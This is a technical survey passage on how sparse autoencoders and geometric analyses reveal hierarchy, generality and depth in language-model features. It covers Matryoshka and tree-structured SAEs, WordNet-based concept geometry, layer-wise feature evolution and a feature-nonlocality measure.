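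New latents in a larger dictionary are not always children of old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes adding latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had lacked. Others made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction.

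Larger dictionaries can also merge features that have no hierarchical relation. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them. "Blue square" is narrower than both "blue" and "square", but the larger dictionary has no latent for either.

One way to recover such components is to train a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a latent for "Einstein" decomposes into meta-SAE latents, or meta-latents, for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Meta-latents also tend to resemble latents from smaller SAEs. A latent that looks like a single narrow feature may therefore contain several broader ones.

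Not all of them are its parents, however. Einstein was a scientist and a famous person, but he was not a kind of Germany.

### Designs that build in a hierarchy

Several SAE designs are meant to keep broad latents intact. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Bussmann and colleagues used five, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents.

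Suppose the punctuation latent is in the smallest dictionary and the comma latent is outside it. In a faithful code, the smallest dictionary reconstructs a comma as $p$, with an error of $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$. If the comma latent has absorbed the punctuation direction, the smallest dictionary produces nothing at a comma, and its error rises to $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$, which penalizes absorption. This penalty does not apply if both latents first enter in the same nested dictionary, because they are then always available together.

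With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the standard SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues expect this design to make collapse easier, because when the parent latent is already active, activating a child latent lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. In the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 0.375 to 0.25.

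*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the H-SAE, which directly assigns child latents to parents, unlike a Matryoshka SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-latents, which runs only when the top-level latent is active and activates at most one sub-latent at a time. The design follows a theory in which "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" direction and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, so the sub-latent only has to supply the second direction.

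*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similarly named HSAE that uses feature splitting as a clue to hierarchy. It trains four SAEs of increasing size together and links most latents to a parent in the next smaller one. An extra loss term makes the parent's contribution to the reconstruction resemble the sum of its children's contributions, and training occasionally swaps the two at random. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation separately, so a child here represents its full concept, including the part it shares with its parent. A child can also fire without its parent.

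The Tree SAE, by contrast, has a strict gate between each child and its assigned parent, which Cao and colleagues define as follows:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_c$ is the child's activation before the gate, and the stars mark final activations. The gate makes full absorption between the two impossible, because the child can't be active when the parent is inactive. A latent elsewhere in the tree can still absorb the parent's direction. In tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than standard SAEs.

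### Why enforced inclusion is not evidence of hierarchy

A gate would give perfect coverage even if it tied a "divorce" latent to a "comma" latent. Coverage among assigned pairs in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE therefore can't show that the language model arranges its features the same way.

The way the Tree SAE assigns children makes this concern more serious. During training, it periodically moves inactive latents to new parents, favouring parents that fire often or leave large reconstruction errors, regardless of similarity in meaning. A moved latent must then learn to represent something useful within its new parent's firing set, which may well be a subcategory but could be anything that often occurs there.

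In some of the H-SAE's published examples, the sub-latents share a topic with their parent latent but don't represent kinds of the parent concept. The "marriage" latent has sub-latents for engagement and divorce, and the "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford.

The HSAE has no gate, so its coverage could have been low. For Gemma 2, parents fired on 77% of their children's tokens on average, compared with 66% when Luo and colleagues trained the SAEs separately and matched latents afterwards. Most of this difference comes from training for agreement. The 66% is better evidence about Gemma 2, though the matching procedure selected latents with similar encoder directions, which tend to fire together anyway. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%, so even after training, most child firings occurred without the parent.

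Another of their experiments suggests that an SAE can readily fit a tree it is given. They measured how often a parent's firing differed from a simple rule, that a parent fires exactly when at least one of its children does. The mismatch score was 36.1 for separately trained SAEs and 21.3 for the full HSAE. When they fixed the tree early in training, the score was 24.2, so about four fifths of the improvement remained. The early tree was not arbitrary, since it already linked similar latents, but most of the improvement did not require finding better parents later.

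The reductions in absorption are much more reliable evidence, because spelling determines which tokens a first-letter latent should fire on, regardless of the SAE's hierarchy. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 shows that Matryoshka training recovers broad letter features that a standard SAE obscures. On a related measure, the HSAE's largest dictionary had 7.8% absorption, against 15.6% for a comparable standard SAE, although its smallest dictionary did slightly worse than the standard one. Muchane and colleagues report lower absorption for the H-SAE as well.

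Outside checks also support some other gains. Bussmann and colleagues found that removing a few latents from Matryoshka SAEs was better than the alternatives at stopping a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. Muchane and colleagues translated English sentences into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents differed in the H-SAE, compared with 9.8 in a standard SAE. The H-SAE had fewer differences for all six language pairs. Nothing in its design is specific to languages, though any SAE with coarser latents might show more overlap.

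These results show that the latents are more useful or more complete, but they do not show that the model organises its features in a tree. Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers can compare latents with known facts about the board. They found no clear advantage, and a slight disadvantage when many latents were active at once.

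## Generality of meaning, judged by taxonomies and labels

Semantic generality depends only on what two features mean, so absorption and dictionary size can't change it. For example, "punctuation mark" is more general than "comma" whether or not an SAE has a latent for either. But a network's features come without definitions, so researchers have to work out what each one means and how broad that meaning is.

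### Extension and intension

A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the condition something must meet for the concept to apply. The extension of "even number" includes 2, 4 and 6, and its intension is divisibility by two. One concept is broader than another if its extension contains everything in the other's and more. The narrower concept usually has a stricter intension. For example, "comma inside a date" is narrower than "comma" because it also requires a date around the comma.

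Two concepts can have the same extension but different intensions. A standard example in philosophy is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which mean different things but apply to the same animals, so neither is broader.

Unlike a firing set, an extension includes everything the concept could apply to, not just the tokens in one collection of texts.

Intensions are hard to write down. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a three-legged cat is still a cat, so having four legs can't be a condition for being one. Listing the words a concept applies to is easier. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) does this with the tokens in a model's vocabulary, and ranks "mammal" below "animal" because every mammal word, such as "dog", is also an animal word.

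### Kinds and parts

"Bird" is a more general word than "sparrow" because every sparrow is a kind of bird. Whatever is true of all birds, such as hatching from eggs, is therefore also true of sparrows. Linguists call this kind-of relation hypernymy and the broader word the hypernym. A diagram could also place "bird" above "wing", but a wing is part of a bird, so "bird" is not its hypernym and facts about all birds don't carry over to it.

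A simple way to test whether X is a kind of Y is to ask whether every X is a Y. Every comma is a punctuation mark, but Tokyo is not "a Japan". The answer can depend on how one words the features. If they mean "place in Tokyo" and "place in Japan", the second is broader, because every place in Tokyo is in Japan.

### Levels from WordNet and from written descriptions

WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each synset to broader ones, up to a single root for all nouns. Researchers can measure a concept's level by counting the links between its synset and the root.

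However, steps in a taxonomy vary in how much they narrow a meaning. Below "animal", WordNet has "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" where most people would expect "fish". Park and colleagues found these categories awkward enough that they used ChatGPT to write word lists for their illustrations.

A synset can also have several parents. WordNet lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", and the path to the root through "domestic animal" is several steps shorter. Park and colleagues use one parent for each synset. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, choose the parents that give the longest path to the root, then remove unsuitable words and close the gaps this leaves. The same word can therefore be at different levels in two studies that use WordNet. Words with several meanings are also a problem because they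 belong in more than one place, as "crane" does among the birds and the machines.

WordNet has no entry for what most SAE latents represent, such as "comma inside a date". Researchers often describe these latents by giving a language model the texts on which each one fires most strongly and asking for a short description. They can then judge which of two descriptions is broader.

This ranks the descriptions, which may be broader or narrower than the latents. A description can be too narrow if it is based on the strongest firings, which may show only part of what a latent responds to. If they are all on commas, the description will probably be "commas", even if the latent also fires weakly on semicolons. Including examples where the latent doesn't fire helps, because commas alone fit both "commas" and "punctuation marks". A description can also be too broad. The latent in Gemma 2 that detects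 words starting with S would probably be described as "words starting with S", although it doesn't fire on "short".

### Broader words and the contexts of narrower ones

Linguists have tried to measure generality from text alone. According to the distributional inclusion hypothesis, a broader word occurs in most of the typical contexts of a narrower one. If people write that sparrows sing, nest and migrate, they should also write that birds do. A related idea, the distributional informativeness hypothesis, is that broader words occur in less informative contexts.

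Both have had mixed success. In *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality*, Nguyen, Köper and colleagues (2017) compared measures on collections of word pairs. They scored each measure by average precision, which is 1 if all the kind-of pairs come first in the ranking. In one collection, BLESS, 1,337 of 26,554 pairs are kind-of, so a random ranking would score about 0.05, and the best earlier measure scored 0.051. When the task was only to separate kind-of from part-of pairs, the best earlier measure scored 0.76 on BLESS, where chance is about 0.31, but 0.675 on another collection, EVALution, where chance is about 0.67.

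Telling which of two related words is broader is easier than detecting that one is a kind of the other. On pairs already known to have this relation, an earlier measure of informativeness picked the broader word 87% of the time. Contexts may therefore help to show which word is broader, even when they don't reveal the relation itself.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, HyperVec, raised the BLESS score to 0.454. But they trained it on WordNet pairs, excluding those in the test, so the improvement depends on a taxonomy that people wrote.

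The inclusion hypothesis fails partly because people choose words for a purpose. "Flap" is more typical of "bird" than of "animal", as Nguyen and colleagues note, and "rights" is more typical of "animal". Someone watching a sparrow land is unlikely to write that an animal landed, even though that would be true.

The same is true of features. In a news story about a company that lost a lawsuit over a misplaced comma, the features "comma" and "contract" may help a model predict the next word while "punctuation mark" does not. If the "punctuation mark" feature stays inactive, its coverage of "comma" falls, even though a comma is still a punctuation mark.

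### A child vector as its parent plus a refinement

Park and colleagues looked for semantic generality in the geometry of a model's final layer. A language model predicts the next token by comparing a vector for the text so far, $\ell$, with an output vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$. The larger the dot product, the likelier the token. The logarithm of the odds of one token against another is

$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \ell \cdot \bigl(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\bigr)$$

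Suppose we add a vector $v_{\text{animal}}$ to $\ell$ to make animal words more likely. If the vector represents only "animal", it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "sparrow". The formula then requires $v_{\text{animal}}$ to have the same dot product with every animal word.

Park and colleagues use this requirement to give each vector a length as well as a direction. They then prove that if such vectors exist, a child vector is its parent plus a refinement at right angles to it:

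$$v_{\text{mammal}} = v_{\text{animal}} + r, \qquad v_{\text{animal}} \cdot r = 0$$

The refinement $r$ separates mammals from other animals. Adding $v_{\text{animal}}$ should not affect the choice between them, and in the coordinates Park and colleagues use, the vectors for independent choices are orthogonal.

For example, if $v_{\text{animal}} = (3, 0)$ and $v_{\text{mammal}} = (3, 4)$, the refinement is $(0, 4)$. The two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they are not at right angles. Their order also matters. If we treat "mammal" as the parent, the difference is $(0, -4)$, which has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with $v_{\text{mammal}}$.

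Their main tests used the language model Gemma 2B and 593 noun synsets from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They first whitened the output vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then found a vector for each synset that separates the synset's words from the rest of the vocabulary and has a similar dot product with each of those words. Vectors fitted on 70% of a synset's words generally worked on the other 30%. The results were similar with 364 verb synsets and with Llama 3.

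The refinements were nearly perpendicular to the parents. Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the vector that points from "plant" to "animal". On average, the odds of animal words against plant words rose by a factor of about 170, while the odds of reptile words against mammal words hardly changed. For a typical pair of one reptile word and one mammal word, however, the odds rose or fell by a factor of about three.

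### How much of the geometry comes from the method

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the right angles would appear almost anywhere. They got similar plots when they repeated the analysis with nonsense categories made of random words, and with output vectors from an untrained model.

They explain this with a made-up language of six tokens, "a" to "f", in six dimensions. Whitening puts all six vectors at right angles. Now declare that "a", "b" and "c" are "bleggs", and that "a" is a particular kind of blegg called a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, which have length 1, then

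$$v_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (v_{\text{lant}} - v_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

(They use sums, which make this product −2, but the argument also works with averages.) The pattern appears even though the categories are meaningless. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't put them all at right angles. But random vectors in that many dimensions have cosine similarities of only about 0.02, so they are nearly at right angles.

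In a published reply, Park agreed that the first version of the study lacked baselines and described those added since. The first of these replaced each parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine similarities far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a child vector and an unrelated "parent" vector are equally long and at right angles, subtracting the parent from the child gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the parent is −0.71. The baseline therefore shows that a child vector contains its real parent's direction, but that could follow from the two concepts sharing words.

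The second baseline shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, so that "mammal" and "animal" became nested sets of random vectors. The right angles remained, which confirmed that nesting alone can produce them. Park and colleagues then estimated each synset's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's words. The cosine similarities fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

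That last comparison is good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning as well as shared word lists, and so is a comparison between siblings. In the real model, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar, as expected if both include "animal". After shuffling, they are nearly at right angles, even though the two lists share few words in either case.

The results cover only single-token words and the final layer, and the right angles disappear without whitening. The test also starts from pairs that WordNet has already ranked. Nested sets of random words can pass the test too, so passing it doesn't show on its own that one concept is a kind of another.

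### What word co-occurrence explains

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from the effect that adding concept vectors should have. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler explanation, which is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ close together, the method depends on

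$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance. Nava and Wyart found that its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. They then asked what geometry would result if $M_{ij}$ depended only on that distance.

The example is a seven-word hierarchy with "organism" at the top and "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". The fitted curve is $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two words. It gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree".

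The principal components of the word vectors are the directions along which they vary most, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much. To find the eigenvalue for "bird against fish", give "bird" a value of +1, "fish" −1 and the other words 0, then multiply by the matrix. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions cancel. At "bird" the result is $1.97 - 0.17 = 1.80$, which is the eigenvalue. The split between plants and animals has a larger one, because the words on each side reinforce one another. The four largest eigenvalues under this curve are:

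| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Birds against fish | 1.80 |
| Flowers against trees | 1.80 |

The broad distinction therefore comes before the two narrow ones. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits follow this coarse-to-fine order in any balanced tree where each category divides in two, as long as $M_{ij}$ is positive and falls with distance. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so real data may mix their components.

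They found the predicted pattern for these seven words in both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors. They then sampled many larger trees from WordNet, each with 15 words. In both models, the leading components matched the predicted ones much better than when they shuffled the words.

Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' right-angle test on Gemma and on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve. Both gave cosine similarities near zero, but even the artificial vectors' were not exactly zero. They did not report the test on word2vec vectors learned from real text, so for those vectors the evidence is only for the coarse-to-fine components.

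These results undermine the inference that the geometry reflects a special mechanism for hierarchy, because a model that learned only which words tend to appear together would have much the same arrangement. The results do not show that the arrangement is an artefact, or that a language model makes no use of it. Gemma also learned from text, and simple statistics can produce useful structure.

Co-occurrence also leaves much of semantic generality undetermined. Distance is symmetric, so it can't show that "plant" is broader than "tree". The component that separates plants from animals groups "plant", "tree" and "flower" together without showing which is broadest. "Wheel" presumably appears near "car" quite often, although a wheel is not a kind of car.

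### Intermediate layers and names with several tokens

Each output vector belongs to one token, so neither study covers multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" or the layers where a model resolves what a name refers to. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) covers both with a method called linear hierarchical encoding.

For a phrase such as "Osaka is part of", they take the model's vector at the last token of "Osaka" in an intermediate layer, $s$. They approximate the model's computation from this vector to the one for "Japan" in a later layer by

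$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Here $W$ records how small changes in the first vector affect the second, averaged over examples. The method fits a separate approximation for each subject area and level, such as city to country or country to region. It then runs each approximation backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", and assigns a new name to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the name's vector.

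They tested four models on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, keeping only examples that the model already answered correctly. The test examples came from branches not used to fit $W$. For locations, for example, they fitted $W$ on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organisations, with the other areas in between. It outperformed a standard linear classifier in every area. Some errors affected only one level of the taxonomy. For example, the method correctly placed the Chinese city of Leping in Eastern Asia but also placed it in India, and it correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but also classified it as a fish.

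To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues changed them while the model ran. For "Paris", they would subtract "part of France", add "part of Germany" and check whether "Germany" became the more likely answer. This worked in 35% to 67% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the area. On a set of examples shared by all four models, the method identified the right parent for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but the intervention worked only 12% of the time. The ability to read a parent from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

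The method worked best with about 150–250 dimensions out of several thousand. Directions fitted in one area often identified parents in another, but intervening with them there mostly failed. The parts of the representation that affect the answer seem largely specific to each area.

This is evidence about membership more than breadth. The researchers supply the levels, and the method finds which parent a name belongs to. The data also mix different relations. Osaka is part of Japan, Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player, and a cetacean is a kind of mammal. Good results across all of them don't show that a model represents the "kind of" relation differently from the others.

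Context may also complicate the idea of a parent plus an independent refinement. Houghton and colleagues studied words in grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They split the average vector for word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The first term is the overall average, the next two belong to the word and the class, and the last, $\gamma$, is specific to their combination, such as "walk" used as a verb. In six language models, the word and class parts were nearly at right angles, but $\gamma$ was always present, grew across the layers and overlapped with both. This suggests that adding a broad component and a narrow one may miss part of how a model represents a word in a sentence. It doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues, because a grammatical class is not a WordNet category.

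### Whether models learn broad distinctions first

If broad splits account for more of the variation in word vectors, a network might learn them first. Theory supports this for simple linear networks, which learn the largest components of their data earliest, but there is less evidence for language models.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked GPT-2 small across 450 versions saved during training. They studied verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. For example, the next word is usually a recipient, such as "public", after "give to the" and a place, such as "airport", after "go to the". They measured how much the model's predictions differed between verbs of the same class and between verbs of different classes.

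Verbs like "give" began to separate from verbs like "go" 50 training steps before verbs within each class began to separate from one another. The difference between the classes peaked at around step 3,000, while verbs within each class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. The result was less clear for verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", where differences between and within classes appeared at the same time.

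Counts of how often words appear together don't alone explain the order. Jian and Manning also represented each verb in the first comparison by counts of the words around it, and gradually increased the amount of text counted. Verbs in the same class first became less similar and later more similar, and the two classes were not clearly distinct until that later stage.

GPT-2 learned the broad distinction first in one of the two comparisons, and did not learn the narrow one first in either. Jian and Manning repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but on only one kind of model. They also measured predictions, which can't show when a particular internal feature formed. The broad distinction was between classes of verbs and the narrow one was between individual verbs, so it is not clear that a model would learn "animal" before "mammal". Frequency could reverse the order for some features.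 A model sees commas constantly, and may have a good comma feature well before it has seen enough semicolons and dashes to group them all as punctuation.

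## Computational depth and the amount of context a feature reads

Researchers often call "punctuation mark" a low-level feature and "sarcasm" a high-level one because they expect to find the first in a model's early layers and the second in later ones. But a layer number can stand for three different quantities:

- The measured layer is wherever a researcher happened to train an SAE or a probe.
- The layer of first appearance is the earliest one whose activations contain the feature.
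- The computation length is the number of successive steps needed to get from the input to the feature by the shortest route that works.

Computational depth, the third of the four criteria, means computation length. The other two are easier to measure, so researchers often use them instead.

The three can differ widely. A comma latent found at layer 20 may have needed no computation, since the embedding already identifies commas. Suppose the MLP in layer 9 is the first to detect words with a double letter, using only the embedding, which the residual stream still carries. This feature first appears at layer 9 but takes only one step of computation.

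If each layer counts as one step, the number of steps needed to compute a feature is at most the number of the layer where it first appears, which may be earlier than the layer where it was measured. So a layer number only gives an upper limit on a feature's depth. Finding one feature at layer 3 and another at layer 12 doesn't show that the second is deeper.

### How the residual stream hides a feature's origin

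The residual stream is a running sum of every earlier layer's output, each with a weight of 1 in the standard design that *DepthBench* (2026) describes, so its vector is almost the same at neighbouring layers. If ten layers each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the sums after nine and ten layers have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{9/10} \approx 0.95$, even though the tenth layer added something completely new.

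Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured this similarity in sixteen language models. They compared the activations at every pair of layers and combined the results into one number, which is $L$ if the activations at all $L$ layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. If every layer adds something unrelated to what the others add, the number is only $2L/(L+1)$, or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the models scored 20–44% below this, largely because different layers add similar vectors. An SAE trained on layer 20 therefore mostly has to reconstruct what was already there at layer 19, though Gahtan and colleagues stress that the low scores are not evidence that the models waste their layers.

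To find where a feature first appears, researchers have to match latents between layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, using a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers. They counted a latent as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. A latent for "panic" was passed on at every layer from 0 to 5, so anyone who looked only at layer 5 would place its first appearance five layers too late. The automatic descriptions of these nearly identical latents ranged from instances of the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis, so someone comparing them might have mistakenly thought that the feature was becoming more abstract.

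By the same standard, more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared, and in later layers about 80% did. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. These results may differ because of how similar two features must be to count as a match. A latent can also lack a match because the next layer's SAE divides the same information differently, as in feature splitting, so the layer where a latent first appears depends partly on the SAEs.

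Running one SAE on every layer doesn't solve the problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes applying an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers. The SAE left 14% of the variation unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7 and 77% at layer 4. One latent fired on at most 38% of the tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6. As a result, latents that mostly fired without it at layer 8 fired only when it did at layer 6, which made it falsely appear to be their parent.

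Another option is to train a single SAE on all layers together, as in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). Its latents can be compared directly between layers, and in larger models they tend to be active at more layers. The basic method, though, assumes that the model keeps each feature in the same direction at every layer.

### Counting the steps in a computation

Even if we correctly identify the layer where a feature first appears, that layer can overstate the computation length, because information can skip layers. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), a paper on image networks, gives the example of a block with two layers and a shortcut around both. Information can pass through two layers or none, so the average path length is 1. This average describes the network and doesn't give the depth of any one feature. A feature that needs both layers has a depth of 2, and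 one that was already in the block's input needs no further steps.

Counting the steps for a single feature requires knowing which earlier results it uses. To trace these, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph in which each edge is a direct contribution from one latent to another. A path with several edges is an indirect contribution, so the number of edges between the input tokens and a latent could be used to estimate its computation length.

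In one example, a small model had to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. Latents for words such as "Digital" contributed to latents that promote the word's first letter, and these contributed to a latent that promotes "DAG". Each group of latents also contributed directly to the output, so there were both long and short routes to the same answer, and the shortest may not have been enough to produce it.

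These graphs leave out some steps. Ameisen and colleagues treat the positions that each attention layer draws on as fixed, so they don't count the computation that selects those positions. A cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look shorter than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step contributions that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties can favour the shorter version, much as they favour absorption.

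Because computation length is so hard to measure, most evidence about depth and abstraction concerns layers.

### Why deeper features might be more abstract

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave two reasons to expect more abstract features in deeper layers. First, networks can often build more abstract concepts from less abstract ones. An image network might build "wheel" from curves and "car" from wheels and windows, so it would have to compute "car" in a later layer than "wheel". Second, depth lets a network reuse each feature in many later ones, so the same wheel detector can help detect cars, bicycles and prams.

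The other reason is that more abstract concepts are usually invariant to local changes in the input. A photograph still shows a cat if the cat moves slightly or the light changes, although every pixel may be different. A feature that stays the same under such changes has to be a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, and a network can build up such a function over several layers. Some image networks have some of this invariance built in through pooling, which combines the responses at neighbouring positions.

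Both arguments are about what depth makes possible, and Bengio and colleagues write only that deep networks "can" lead to abstract features. The first argument places a feature after its parts, but it need not be broader than them. Balcells and colleagues found later latents that were narrower than related earlier ones, and others that were broader. In layer 2, a latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two broader layer-1 latents both did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. In layer 1, a latent for the word "Life" almost always fired when either of two narrower layer-0 latents did, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "Half-Life". These are correlations, so the earlier latents may not have caused the later ones.

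Invariance is more closely tied to breadth than to computational depth, because a feature that is unaffected by more differences between inputs fires on more of them. Some very invariant features need hardly any computation. For example, a feature for the first token of a text fires regardless of the words, and a model can compute it from position alone.

### A theorem about depth in linear networks

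*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves a more precise result for networks made only of linear steps. It defines abstraction geometrically, by whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts.

Suppose a network receives pictures of squares and circles, each either red or blue. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape direction for red pictures. The same subtraction for blue pictures gives a second direction. The abstraction score $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the two. If $\alpha$ is 1, squares differ from circles in the same direction for both colours, and a probe trained on red shapes should also work on blue ones.

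The inputs have such a score, $\alpha_x$, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce, with a score of $\alpha_y$. After training, the last of $L$ hidden layers has a score $\alpha_L$ that satisfies

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$$

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. On the stretched scale, the last layer's abstraction is a weighted average of the inputs' and the targets', and the targets count for more as the network gets deeper. For example:

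| Inputs | Targets | Last layer, 1 hidden layer | Last layer, 9 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Extra layers therefore make the result more abstract only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the second row, they make it less abstract. Within one network, the score moves in equal steps on the stretched scale from the inputs' value to the last layer's.

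Bengio and colleagues wrote that linear steps cannot be stacked to form more abstract features, since several in a row amount to one. The theorem is consistent with this because the two groups mean different things by "abstract". A linear network can raise $\alpha$ by stretching the direction that separates squares from circles and shrinking the directions in which that difference varies with colour, but it cannot compute a category that a single linear step couldn't pick out from the input. Every feature in a linear network is one linear step from the input, however many layers there are, so the theorem describes a case where abstraction, in the geometric sense, rises with the layer number while the computation length stays the same.

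The proof assumes, among other simplifications, only two concepts with two values each, symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current features. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common types of nonlinear function either weaken $\alpha$ or leave it unchanged. But when they trained small image networks on pictures of coloured shapes, $\alpha$ was higher in networks with more layers and rose from layer to layer within a network. It also improved in later layers of DINOv3, a much larger image model. It is less clear what to expect in language models. The next word in a text is a noisy target, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the targets may not be more abstract than the inputs.

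### How feature nonlocality measures context reach

Another approach is to measure how much of the text a feature depends on. A feature for the name "Robert" may need only the current token, while one for an uncertain tone may depend on a whole paragraph. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) introduced a measure of this dependence called feature nonlocality.

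They start with a text on which the latent fires at position $T$. For each position $t$ up to and including $T$, they calculate how much the latent's activation $z$ would respond to a small change in the embedding $x_t$. This response is the gradient of $z$ with respect to $x_t$, and its squared length is the position's influence:

$$J(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2$$

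They then normalise the influences, dividing each by the total so that they add up to 1:

$$p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'} J(t')}$$

Finally, they compute the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the influence is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

If a single position has all the influence, $H$ is 0 bits. If $T$ positions share it equally, $H$ is $\log_2 T$.

Take a text of four tokens that ends in a comma. A comma latent might have influences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 9.7, which give shares of 1%, 1%, 1% and 97%. Its nonlocality is

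$$3 \times 0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.97 \times 0.044 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

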